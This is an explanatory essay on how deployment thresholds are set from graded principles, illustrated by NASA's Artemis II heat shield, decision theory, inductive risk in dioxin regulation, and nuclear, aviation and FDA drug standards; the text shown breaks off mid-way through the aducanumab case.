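# Who decides when something is safe enough to deploy: how regulators, militaries and AI companies turn matters of degree into yes-or-no decisions

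## Why can't the evidence alone say where the line should go?

A deployment decision is a choice to put a product, machine or weapon into use or to hold it back. Government agencies make these decisions about nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines, armed forces make them about weapons, and AI companies make them about their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The laws and policies behind these decisions require safety, effectiveness, humaneness or human control. These are graded principles, meaning that a product can satisfy them to a greater or lesser degree. But the decision is yes or no, so there has to be a threshold, the point on the scale where the answer changes from "hold back" to "deploy". People have to choose that threshold because no measurement of the product determines it.

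### A damaged heat shield

NASA, the US space agency, had to make a decision of this kind before it sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Its Orion capsule had returned from an uncrewed trip to the Moon, Artemis I, with a damaged heat shield. According to the space newsletter Moon Monday, NASA's engineers concluded that the shield had cracked and lost chunks because its material was not porous enough to let hot gas escape during re-entry. For the crewed flight, Artemis II, the agency kept the same shield and changed the re-entry path. One person quoted in Scientific American pointed out that a different shield would have delayed the flight further.

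Two former astronauts examined the engineering of the heat shield and came to opposite conclusions. Danny Olivas, who had served on a NASA-appointed independent review team, called it "a deviant heat shield" in a CNN report carried by KEYT, but believed NASA had the problem under control. According to TechSpot, his doubts had eased when he saw how closely NASA's computer model of the cracking matched the Artemis I flight data and the laboratory tests. Charlie Camarda, a heat-shield specialist, thought the same model "simplistic" because it could predict when cracks start but not the stresses that make them grow. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, sided with his engineers. He said at the start of the January review meeting that he accepted the plan to fly, according to a reporter's account reproduced on the blog Behind the Black. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts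 safe?* reported that both former astronauts also appeared to accept the plan after meeting the engineers. But in The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*, published while the crew was still in space, Camarda said NASA should never have launched.

The Artemis II capsule splashed down on 10 April, and Navy divers photographed its heat shield from below (NASA, *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown*, 2026). In October, NASA (2026) reported that the shield had performed as expected. The agency counted nine spots where charred material had come away, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

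That count is real evidence in favour of the new flight path, but the crew's survival by itself is weak evidence. If the chance of disaster was 1%, a crew would come home 99 times in 100, and if it was 10%, 90 times in 100, so one safe return does little to show which figure is right. It also doesn't settle whether a 1% chance would have been acceptable. Francesco Panerai, an aerospace engineer at the University of Illinois who had once worked on heat protection at NASA, told The Planetary Society: "It can be flown safe, within acceptable risks." He presented this as a finding from the data. The data could support an estimate of the risk but not the judgment that it was acceptable.

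### Heaps and speed limits

This is partly because words like "safe" are vague. Philosophers study such words through the sorites paradox, named after the Greek for "heap" and usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If adding a single grain can never make the difference, then two grains do not make a heap either, nor do three, and repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs a word that is clearly true at one end of a scale and clearly false at the other, with steps between them so small that no single step seems to matter.

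"Safe enough" fits the pattern. Suppose a capsule with a one-in-a-million chance of killing its crew is safe enough. Adding another one-in-a-million chance can hardly make a safe capsule unsafe. By this reasoning, after about half a million such steps, a capsule that kills its crew on half its flights is also safe enough. An agency follows the same steps when it judges one case at a time, each slightly riskier than the last.

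Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Defenders of the epistemic theory hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary, at some exact number of grains, but that nobody can find out where it is. Most others hold that there are borderline cases in which no fact settles whether the word applies. The supervaluationists among them count a sentence as true only if it is true under every admissible way of making the vague word precise. The dispute changes little for a regulator, because neither view offers a boundary that evidence could reveal. But supervaluationism describes fairly well what a regulator does when setting a numerical limit. The meaning of "safe" rules out absurd limits, such as one death in every two flights, but leaves a wide range of admissible ones, so choosing among them is a decision about how to use the word.

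The regulator can also decline to pick a line and leave it to whoever judges each case. Lawyers call this a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and they call a line fixed beforehand a rule, such as "drive no faster than 90 kilometres an hour". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts or officials give a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow treats detail as a separate question, since either can be simple or elaborate. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, and people can know in advance whether they comply. However, it fits some cases near the line badly. Under the speed limit, a careful driver doing 95 on an empty road is breaking the law, while a reckless one doing 85 in fog is not.

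"Within acceptable risks" is a standard in this sense. Nuclear and aviation regulators have moved closer to rules by writing down probabilities. These are acceptance criteria, meaning thresholds set in advance for judging whether a risk or a result is acceptable. Once a number is written down, people no longer have to argue about what "safe" means in the case at hand, but they can still ask why the number is one in a thousand and not one in a million.

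### The break-even probability

Decision theory offers a way to work the number out, provided that somebody can say how good success would be and how bad failure would be. Suppose deployment brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it fails, the probability of failure is p, and holding back brings neither gain nor loss. The expected value of deploying is the benefit times its probability minus the loss times its probability:

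(1 − p) × B − p × L

Deploying is the better choice when this comes to more than zero, that is, when B is greater than p × (B + L). Dividing both sides by B + L gives the limit:

p < B / (B + L)

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applies the same reasoning to a skater deciding whether to try the ice on a lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so p is 20%. An afternoon's skating would be exactly as good as a soaking would be bad, so B equals L and the limit is 50%. Since p is below the limit, the skater should try the ice.

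The limit falls quickly as L rises. If B is 1 and L is 99, the limit is 1 in 100, or 1%. If L is 999, it is 0.1%. Suppose two officials have read the same test reports and agree that the probability of failure is 0.5%. The first puts the loss at 99, gets an expected value of 0.995 − 0.495, a gain of 0.5, and votes to deploy. The second puts the loss at 999, gets 0.995 − 4.995, a loss of 4, and votes to hold back. They disagree only about the size of the loss, so more testing will lead them to the same vote only if it moves their estimate of p below 0.1% or above 1%.

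Waiting rarely has a value of exactly zero. If it has a value W, for instance because a better heat shield is on the way, then deployment has to be worth more than W, and the limit becomes (B − W) / (B + L). With B at 1, L at 99 and W at 0.5, the limit falls from 1% to 0.5%. If waiting does harm, as when patients die waiting for a drug, W is negative and the limit rises. As Jeffrey notes, the decision depends on the difference in value between the two actions under each hypothesis. After propulsion faults on the Starliner capsule in 2024, NASA brought the capsule back empty and later returned its two astronauts on a SpaceX flight. Because the crew had another way home, even a successful return on Starliner would have gained little, so even a small p would have been above the limit.

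The formula adds B and L as though the same people received both, but the passengers or neighbours who would bear the loss are often not the ones who profit. It also needs a single value for p. Where nobody can justify one, some statisticians have used Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. In the plain choice above, that means holding back whenever failure is possible, because the worst case is −L for deploying and zero for holding back. Jeffrey thought minimax was too pessimistic for general use. He accepted that it suits some situations but admitted that nobody had explained which ones.

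### Who weighs the errors

So far, p has come from the evidence, and B and L have come from somebody's values. This suggests that scientists could report p and leave officials or voters to settle B and L. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers of science have disagreed about whether this division can work.

The argument that evidence alone can't set the line begins with Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner argued that people should demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Before the first atomic bomb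 test, the Manhattan Project's scientists had to judge whether it would start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered what probability they had required for the hypothesis that it would not, and whether anyone had put the question in that form.

This is now known as the argument from inductive risk. Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965 for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In the break-even formula, limiting the probability of failure to 1% means requiring 99% confidence that the product will not fail, and limiting it to 0.1% means requiring 99.9%. Anyone who declares the evidence for safety sufficient has therefore judged, even if only implicitly, how bad it would be to release something dangerous and how bad it would be to hold back something harmless.

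Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. A doctor might want to give children a batch of polio vaccine that is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus, while a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If the evidence is good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, a scientist who calls the batch "safe" or "unsafe" will serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each combine it with the stakes of their own decision. Belief comes in degrees even when action does not. Although "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way", the skater can still be 80% confident in the ice.

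This view has considerable merit, because the 0.5% figure would be more useful to the two officials who agreed on it than the word "safe". But Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so scientists would still have to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He conceded that his view needed a theory of probability nobody yet had, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

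Heather Douglas gave a more damaging answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by examining how scientists arrive at the numbers they report. She studied the case of dioxin, a toxic pollutant that regulators had assessed largely from cancers in laboratory rats, and found that scientists had to choose which kind of error to risk at each stage of the work.

When researchers design the experiment, they must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats will count as an effect. A strict test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm, which leads to weak regulation. A lax test does the reverse and imposes needless costs on industry. (Medicines regulators face the same trade-off when they set the significance level for a clinical trial.) Larger groups of animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

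Another such judgement comes when pathologists examine tissue under a microscope. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the central study in 1978, and pathologists read its slides of rat livers three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 could not agree on how to classify what they saw, so they voted, with four votes enough for what they called a consensus. Douglas argues that reading the slides blind would not have solved the problem, because the livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning. A pathologist could tell which slides mattered and which way a borderline call would push the regulations.

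The last comes in interpreting the results. At the lowest dose, the rats showed no significant increase in cancer. This could plausibly mean either that dioxin is harmless below some dose or that groups of 50 rats are too small to reveal an increase of one in a hundred. An increase of that size would cause a great many cancers in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a harmless dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that did not.

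A defender of Jeffrey could ask for the report to include all three tumour counts, both dose curves and a probability for each. That would be better than a single figure, but each count would still depend on dozens of borderline judgements, and an official setting a limit would need someone to summarise the results. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Katie Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion on practical grounds. Advisers have to communicate their results in some particular form, and they cannot do so without making value judgements.

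Douglas acknowledges that the argument has limits. Wanting a chemical to be harmless is no evidence that it is, and when the chance of error is tiny, the consequences of error hardly affect what a scientist should conclude. Values matter when the evidence supports a range of conclusions, which in the dioxin case differed by as much as a factor of 100. Camarda's complaint about the heat shield also illustrates the argument's limits. He objected to a model that left out crack growth, and any probability computed from that model would have had the same omission.

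### The six parts of a threshold

Because value choices enter at so many points, it helps to separate the six decisions that go into a threshold. The dioxin limits illustrate each one.

| Part | What somebody must settle | In the dioxin case |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | What goes on the scale | Extra lifetime risk of cancer |
| Cut-off | How much is too much | One in a million, the US level at the time for carcinogens with no harmless dose |
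| Evidence standard | How strong the proof must be before the threshold counts as met | A difference between groups of rats that chance would produce at most 5% of the time |
| Burden of proof | Which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive | Industry, if regulators presume that every dose does some harm; the public, if they presume a harmless dose |
| Decision-maker | Who applies the line | Government regulators, relying on pathologists' readings |
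| Revision procedure | How the line or the finding can change | A fresh reading of the old slides, after which the state of Maine relaxed its rules |

People easily confuse the evidence standard with the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the evidence standard is "beyond reasonable doubt", and the prosecution bears the burden, so it loses if the jury cannot decide. A regulator can set a demanding standard and still put the burden on the public, for example by keeping a chemical on sale until someone proves it is harmful.

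A change in any one part can change the outcome while the others stay the same. In 1990, the pathologists reclassified some slides without changing the acceptable level of cancer risk, and a state loosened its regulation. Much of the argument over the heat shield also had little to do with the cut-off. According to The New York Times, Camarda argued that NASA did not understand the odds of failure well enough to launch. His objection was about the evidence standard and who should lose when the evidence falls short of it, so Isaacman could not have answered it by setting a lower acceptable risk.

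## How did nuclear and aviation regulators put a number on "safe enough"?

A regulator could use the break-even formula to set numerical limits for reactors and aircraft, but only if it was willing to put a value on electricity or air travel and on a meltdown or a crash. Most regulators instead compared the new risk with risks people already lived with.

### Accepted risks and alternatives

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned this comparison into a method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached a rough balance between the risks and benefits of long-established activities, so that accident statistics show what people find acceptable. For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in money, measured for example by what participants spent on it. He concluded that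 people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as electricity supply. He also found that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. He calculated that conventional generation killed about four people a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear plants.

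Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. The alternative, as Otway and Cohen (1975) noted in *Revealed Preferences*, is to survey people. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, members of a civic group and their spouses, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people approve of the current balance of risk and benefit. They agreed with him that more beneficial activities may carry more risk, and that voluntary risks deserve more leeway. But they also cared about whether a risk was familiar, controllable and potentially catastrophic. They were not a representative sample of the country, but Starr had not given the support his assumption needed.

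*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Fischhoff and his co-authors, raises the deeper objection that no level of risk is acceptable in itself, because people choose between options, each with its own costs, benefits and risks. A risk worth taking when the alternative is a blackout may not be worth taking once a safer power station is available. W, the value of waiting, represents this effect in the break-even formula. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, also doubted that researchers could identify a socially acceptable threshold, but regulators still needed one.

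### One-tenth of one per cent

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. Congress left the definition to the Atomic Energy Commission and later to its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the early regulators made cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, rather than asking directly how safe was safe enough. Nobody had a method for calculating the risk from a whole reactor until 1975, when probabilistic risk assessment appeared. This method estimates the probability of each combination of equipment failure and human error that could damage a reactor's core.

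After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged it to adopt numerical goals. The committee's 1980 trial version paired each goal with a higher limit, above which the risk would be unacceptable. It based its figures for delayed cancer deaths on coal plants, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. For the same output, it proposed a nuclear limit of 10 deaths and a goal of fewer than two. This compares nuclear power with an alternative, as Fischhoff would have wanted, but the comparison holds only where people would otherwise burn coal.

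The commissioners tried out a simpler set of goals from 1983 and adopted a final policy in August 1986. It has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numbers serve to judge whether plants meet them:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
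- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The commissioners did not derive the 0.1% from a calculation. They thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%. In the early 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer killed about 19 in 10,000. The goals, at 0.1% of those rates, are roughly 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer death.

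### From deaths to core damage

An engineer can't easily design a reactor to those figures, because the number of deaths depends on the wind, the evacuation and how many people live nearby. The NRC therefore worked backwards from deaths to events inside the plant.

The regulator began with damage to the core, because a large release is unlikely without it. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 95 reactors would together average about one such accident a century. For new designs, the commissioners also accepted that the containment, the strong building around the reactor, should fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. Together, the two limits allow less than one accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation in which the core is damaged and the containment fails.

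The 1986 policy had suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it had not defined a large release. After trying for years to define one, the staff concluded in 1993 that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals at that frequency, and the commissioners let them stop. The staff turned to the large early release, in which a significant amount of material escapes before the people nearby can get away. In 1997 they proposed a guideline of one such release per 100,000 reactor-years. They used existing risk assessments to work out that this frequency was needed to meet the prompt-death goal.

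If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, a neighbour's annual risk of prompt death stays below 5 in 10 million as long as the release gives that neighbour less than a 5% chance of dying. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, the cancer risk from these accidents stays within the goal as long as each one gives people within 10 miles, on average, less than a 2% chance of fatal cancer.

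These figures are only as reliable as the risk assessments behind them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The owner first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was only twice as likely. The commissioners said in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large to turn the numbers into licensing requirements.

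The safety goals therefore guide the agency without binding plant owners. NRC staff wrote in a 2000 paper that the policy "was not a regulation". To get a licence, an owner has to comply with the detailed regulations, and the NRC presumes that compliance means adequate protection. The staff use the numbers to help judge whether the regulations are strict enough and whether to allow changes at existing plants. If a plant's calculated risk of core damage is above the benchmark, the staff expect its owner to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it the same.

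They also help decide whether the NRC may order improvements beyond adequate protection. Such an improvement has to increase safety substantially and be worth its cost. In 1983 the agency tried valuing each person-rem avoided at $1,000, where a person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person. An improvement that spared people nearby 200 person-rem would justify spending up to $200,000.

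The goals cover deaths but not contaminated land. The Fukushima accident of 2011 reopened the question of whether they should cover both, and the NRC's staff offered to explore a separate policy on property damage. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update the guidance on costs and benefits instead. The commission had also rejected a revised policy in 2001 that would have included the benchmarks for core damage and early release. According to the NRC history, the policy statement has not changed since 1986.

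### The order to rewrite the nuclear rules

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months and to decide licence applications faster. It also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation does some harm. Regulators had earlier faced the question of whether every dose of dioxin does some harm.

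In July 2026, the NRC proposed the most direct change to a graded principle. For 50 years, users of radioactive materials had to keep exposures below fixed dose limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported that the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the limits. A "graded approach" would require stricter protection for workers as their doses approached a limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "We're just removing the ambiguity". In late August, Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, still described the change as in preparation.

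Under ALARA, a plant whose workers received half the permitted dose still had to look for practical ways to reduce it. Without ALARA that general duty disappears, so doses could rise even though the limits, as Nieh correctly says, would stay where they are. The NRC replied that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that it expected its remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses low.

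Other changes affect the evidence and who examines it. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described a 553-page proposal that might be the most consequential in a generation. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported that in October the NRC finalised its first major change to the reactor rules under the order. Companies may now support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has demonstrated. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Newsroom America also reported a second final rule that month, meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

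In November the NRC announced a narrower role for the advisory committee that had first proposed numerical goals. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supported the change. This change and the two October rules keep the 0.1% goals but alter what counts as evidence, how long opponents have to contest it and which applications get an independent review. Any of these can affect whether a reactor gets its licence.

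### Britain's duty to do more

British law imposes a duty to keep reducing risk, and the numbers are guidance on applying it. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The unsupported side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The board had a defence if making the roadway safe had not been "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that this was a narrower term than "physically possible", and that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The board had to prove its defence and failed. Parliament later put the same test in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which also requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

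The numbers came from the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator. A public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant had asked it to say openly what risks it thought tolerable, and it replied in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988). The scheme divides the yearly risk of death to a member of the public into three zones:

- Above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. This was about the average person's risk of dying on British roads.
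- Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, known as ALARP.
- Below 1 in a million, it is "broadly acceptable", and regulators do not usually press for more.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British reactors, uses the same two figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives them per plant-year, but the regulator's own *Safety Assessment Principles* apply them to the yearly risk to one person off the site from all accidents at that site. If a site has two reactors, the risk from each must therefore be well below the limit.

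The lower British figure falls between the two American goals of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. The British upper limit is 200 times the American goal for prompt death, but it serves a different purpose. A regulator would normally refuse a risk above that limit, and an operator just below it still has to spend money on safety.

How much an operator must spend on safety depends on what counts as grossly disproportionate. Suppose a £2 million filter would cut the chance of an accident that kills 100 people from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. On average it would prevent 100 × 0.00009 = 0.009 deaths a year, or 0.36 over 40 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the value that British officials use, the benefit is £720,000, which is less than the filter costs. But British regulators multiply the benefit by a factor, which the law does not fix but which is typically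 about 2 for low risks and up to 10 near the upper limit. The operator could leave the filter out if the factor were 2, because it would only have to spend up to £1.44 million, but would have to install it if the factor were 10, which raises the limit to £7.2 million.

The factor favours safety where the risk is greatest, but it also lets engineers and regulators argue for almost any precaution. In November 2025 a government-commissioned Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that British nuclear regulation had become too risk-averse and called for regulators to apply ALARP more proportionately. As with the American proposal on ALARA, the dispute is about how much more an operator must do once it is below the limit.

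### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators' best-known limit is for aircraft failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". In 1988 guidance cited by Koessler and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said such a failure should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the accident record. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours from causes connected with their operation and airframe. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls or electrical power, which gives one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They could not add up every system's risk until a design was complete, so they assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic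 failures and divided the allowed risk equally among them. This limited each failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

The figure of a hundred possible failures was an arbitrary assumption, as European guidance states. An aircraft with 500 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would be five times as dangerous as the regulators intended. The number of catastrophes also depends on the size of the fleet. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year fly 3 million hours in total. Across that fleet, a single failure at the limit would happen about once in 333 years, but a hundred of them would cause a catastrophe about every three years. The limit is therefore tolerable for a popular aircraft only if most of its systems fail less often than the limit allows.

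The FAA's binding regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" but doesn't give a number. In its guidance, the agency interprets this phrase as one in a billion. When the FAA rewrote the regulation in 2024, it kept the phrase and added that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The added rule protects passengers if someone has miscalculated the probability.

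### Why nobody can test for it

A manufacturer cannot show by testing alone that a system meets the limit. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two researchers at NASA, set out the problem for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system fails at a constant rate r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. The test must then be long enough that a system at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

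e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 / r = 3 billion hours

That is about 342,000 years of testing without a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years, and a single failure would spoil the result. The test also has to reproduce the conditions of real flights, including the rare ones that expose hidden faults, and after any change to the software the earlier hours may no longer count.

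Engineers get around this for hardware with redundancy. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and a second one takes over, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, provided they fail independently. The tester then needs to measure only the much higher failure rate of each part. Some engineers hoped to do the same for software by having separate teams write different programs for the same task.

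Butler and Finelli argued that combining separately written programs doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that students wrote separately from one specification. In a million test cases, several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and share just one failure in 100, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the limit allows.

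A record of running without failure is also limited evidence of future reliability. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that if a tester knows nothing else about a program, and it has run for a given number of hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A record of 10,000 hours without failure therefore gives little support to a claim about reliability over a billion hours.

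Aviation regulators accept the argument and don't assign a probability to software errors. Instead, they look at how the manufacturer developed the software. For the most critical programs, the manufacturer has to trace every requirement into the code and test each condition that can affect a decision. The amount of work required depends on how severe the manufacturer judges a failure would be, and that judgement can be wrong, as Boeing's was for the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Following every step provides good evidence of careful work, but it doesn't measure whether the software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

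## How does a medicines regulator decide that a drug works well enough?

A medicines regulator can demand a direct test that nobody can run on flight software. A company gives its drug to one group of patients and not to another, and a clear difference between the groups may appear within a few years. The regulator still has to decide what to measure, how strong the result must be and how many times the company must repeat it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) answered these questions mostly by convention. In 2026 its leaders dropped the best known one, the expectation of two successful trials.

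### Substantial evidence

Before 1962, American law required a company to show only that a new drug was safe. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect the company claims. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the statutory definition refers to adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The company bears the burden of proof, so the FDA should refuse a drug if the evidence is inconclusive.

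"Substantial" is a matter of degree, and the law doesn't give a sample size, an error rate or a minimum benefit. The FDA took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", but two trials remained the official starting point.

An adequate and well-controlled trial has a comparison group, whose members usually take a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers normally assign patients to the groups at random and keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking the drug. Before it sees the results, the company must name its primary endpoint, the outcome on which the trial will succeed or fail. If it could choose afterwards among 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰).

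The figure of 2.5% comes from the usual significance level. Trials conventionally allow a 5% chance that a useless drug will appear to make a difference, and half of those false alarms are in the drug's favour. If two independent trials must both succeed, a useless drug gets through with a probability of

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

This is the chance that a useless drug will pass. The chance that a drug that has passed is useless also depends on how many candidates work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 do, and that each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. After one trial, 80 working drugs pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so roughly one in five of the drugs that pass is useless. After a second trial, 64 working drugs remain and, on average, fewer than one useless one. The second trial removes almost all the useless drugs that passed the first,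 but patients also lose 16 drugs that work.

### From the protocol to the signature

The company, known as the sponsor, designs the trial and proposes the endpoint. FDA staff can object to the plan before the trial starts. When the results arrive, doctors and statisticians at the agency review them separately and sometimes disagree. In difficult cases the FDA calls a public meeting of outside advisers, who vote on questions the agency wrote. Their vote isn't binding, and a senior official signs the decision.

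The endpoint matters most when the outcome patients care about takes years to appear. A sponsor may then propose a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for that outcome, such as tumour size for survival. The FDA approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2001 because it restored normal blood counts. Prasad and Makary (2026) point out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that national cancer statistics later showed a sharp fall in deaths as doctors adopted the drug.

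Other surrogates have misled doctors badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients taking either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so a trial that measured only those heartbeats would have been a success.

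Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that show a promising effect on a surrogate. It is open to drugs that treat serious diseases and may offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The sponsor needs substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, but only has to show that this change is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The sponsor must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

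The FDA also grants ordinary approvals based on surrogates. Most of its approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were ordinary ones that used surrogate evidence to extend a drug to new uses, according to a JAMA study reported in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute over a surrogate concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen and Eisai. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen skipped the usual mid-sized trials and ran two large ones of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients in total. The primary endpoint was the score on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

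In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Later that year, with more data, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% more than those on placebo.

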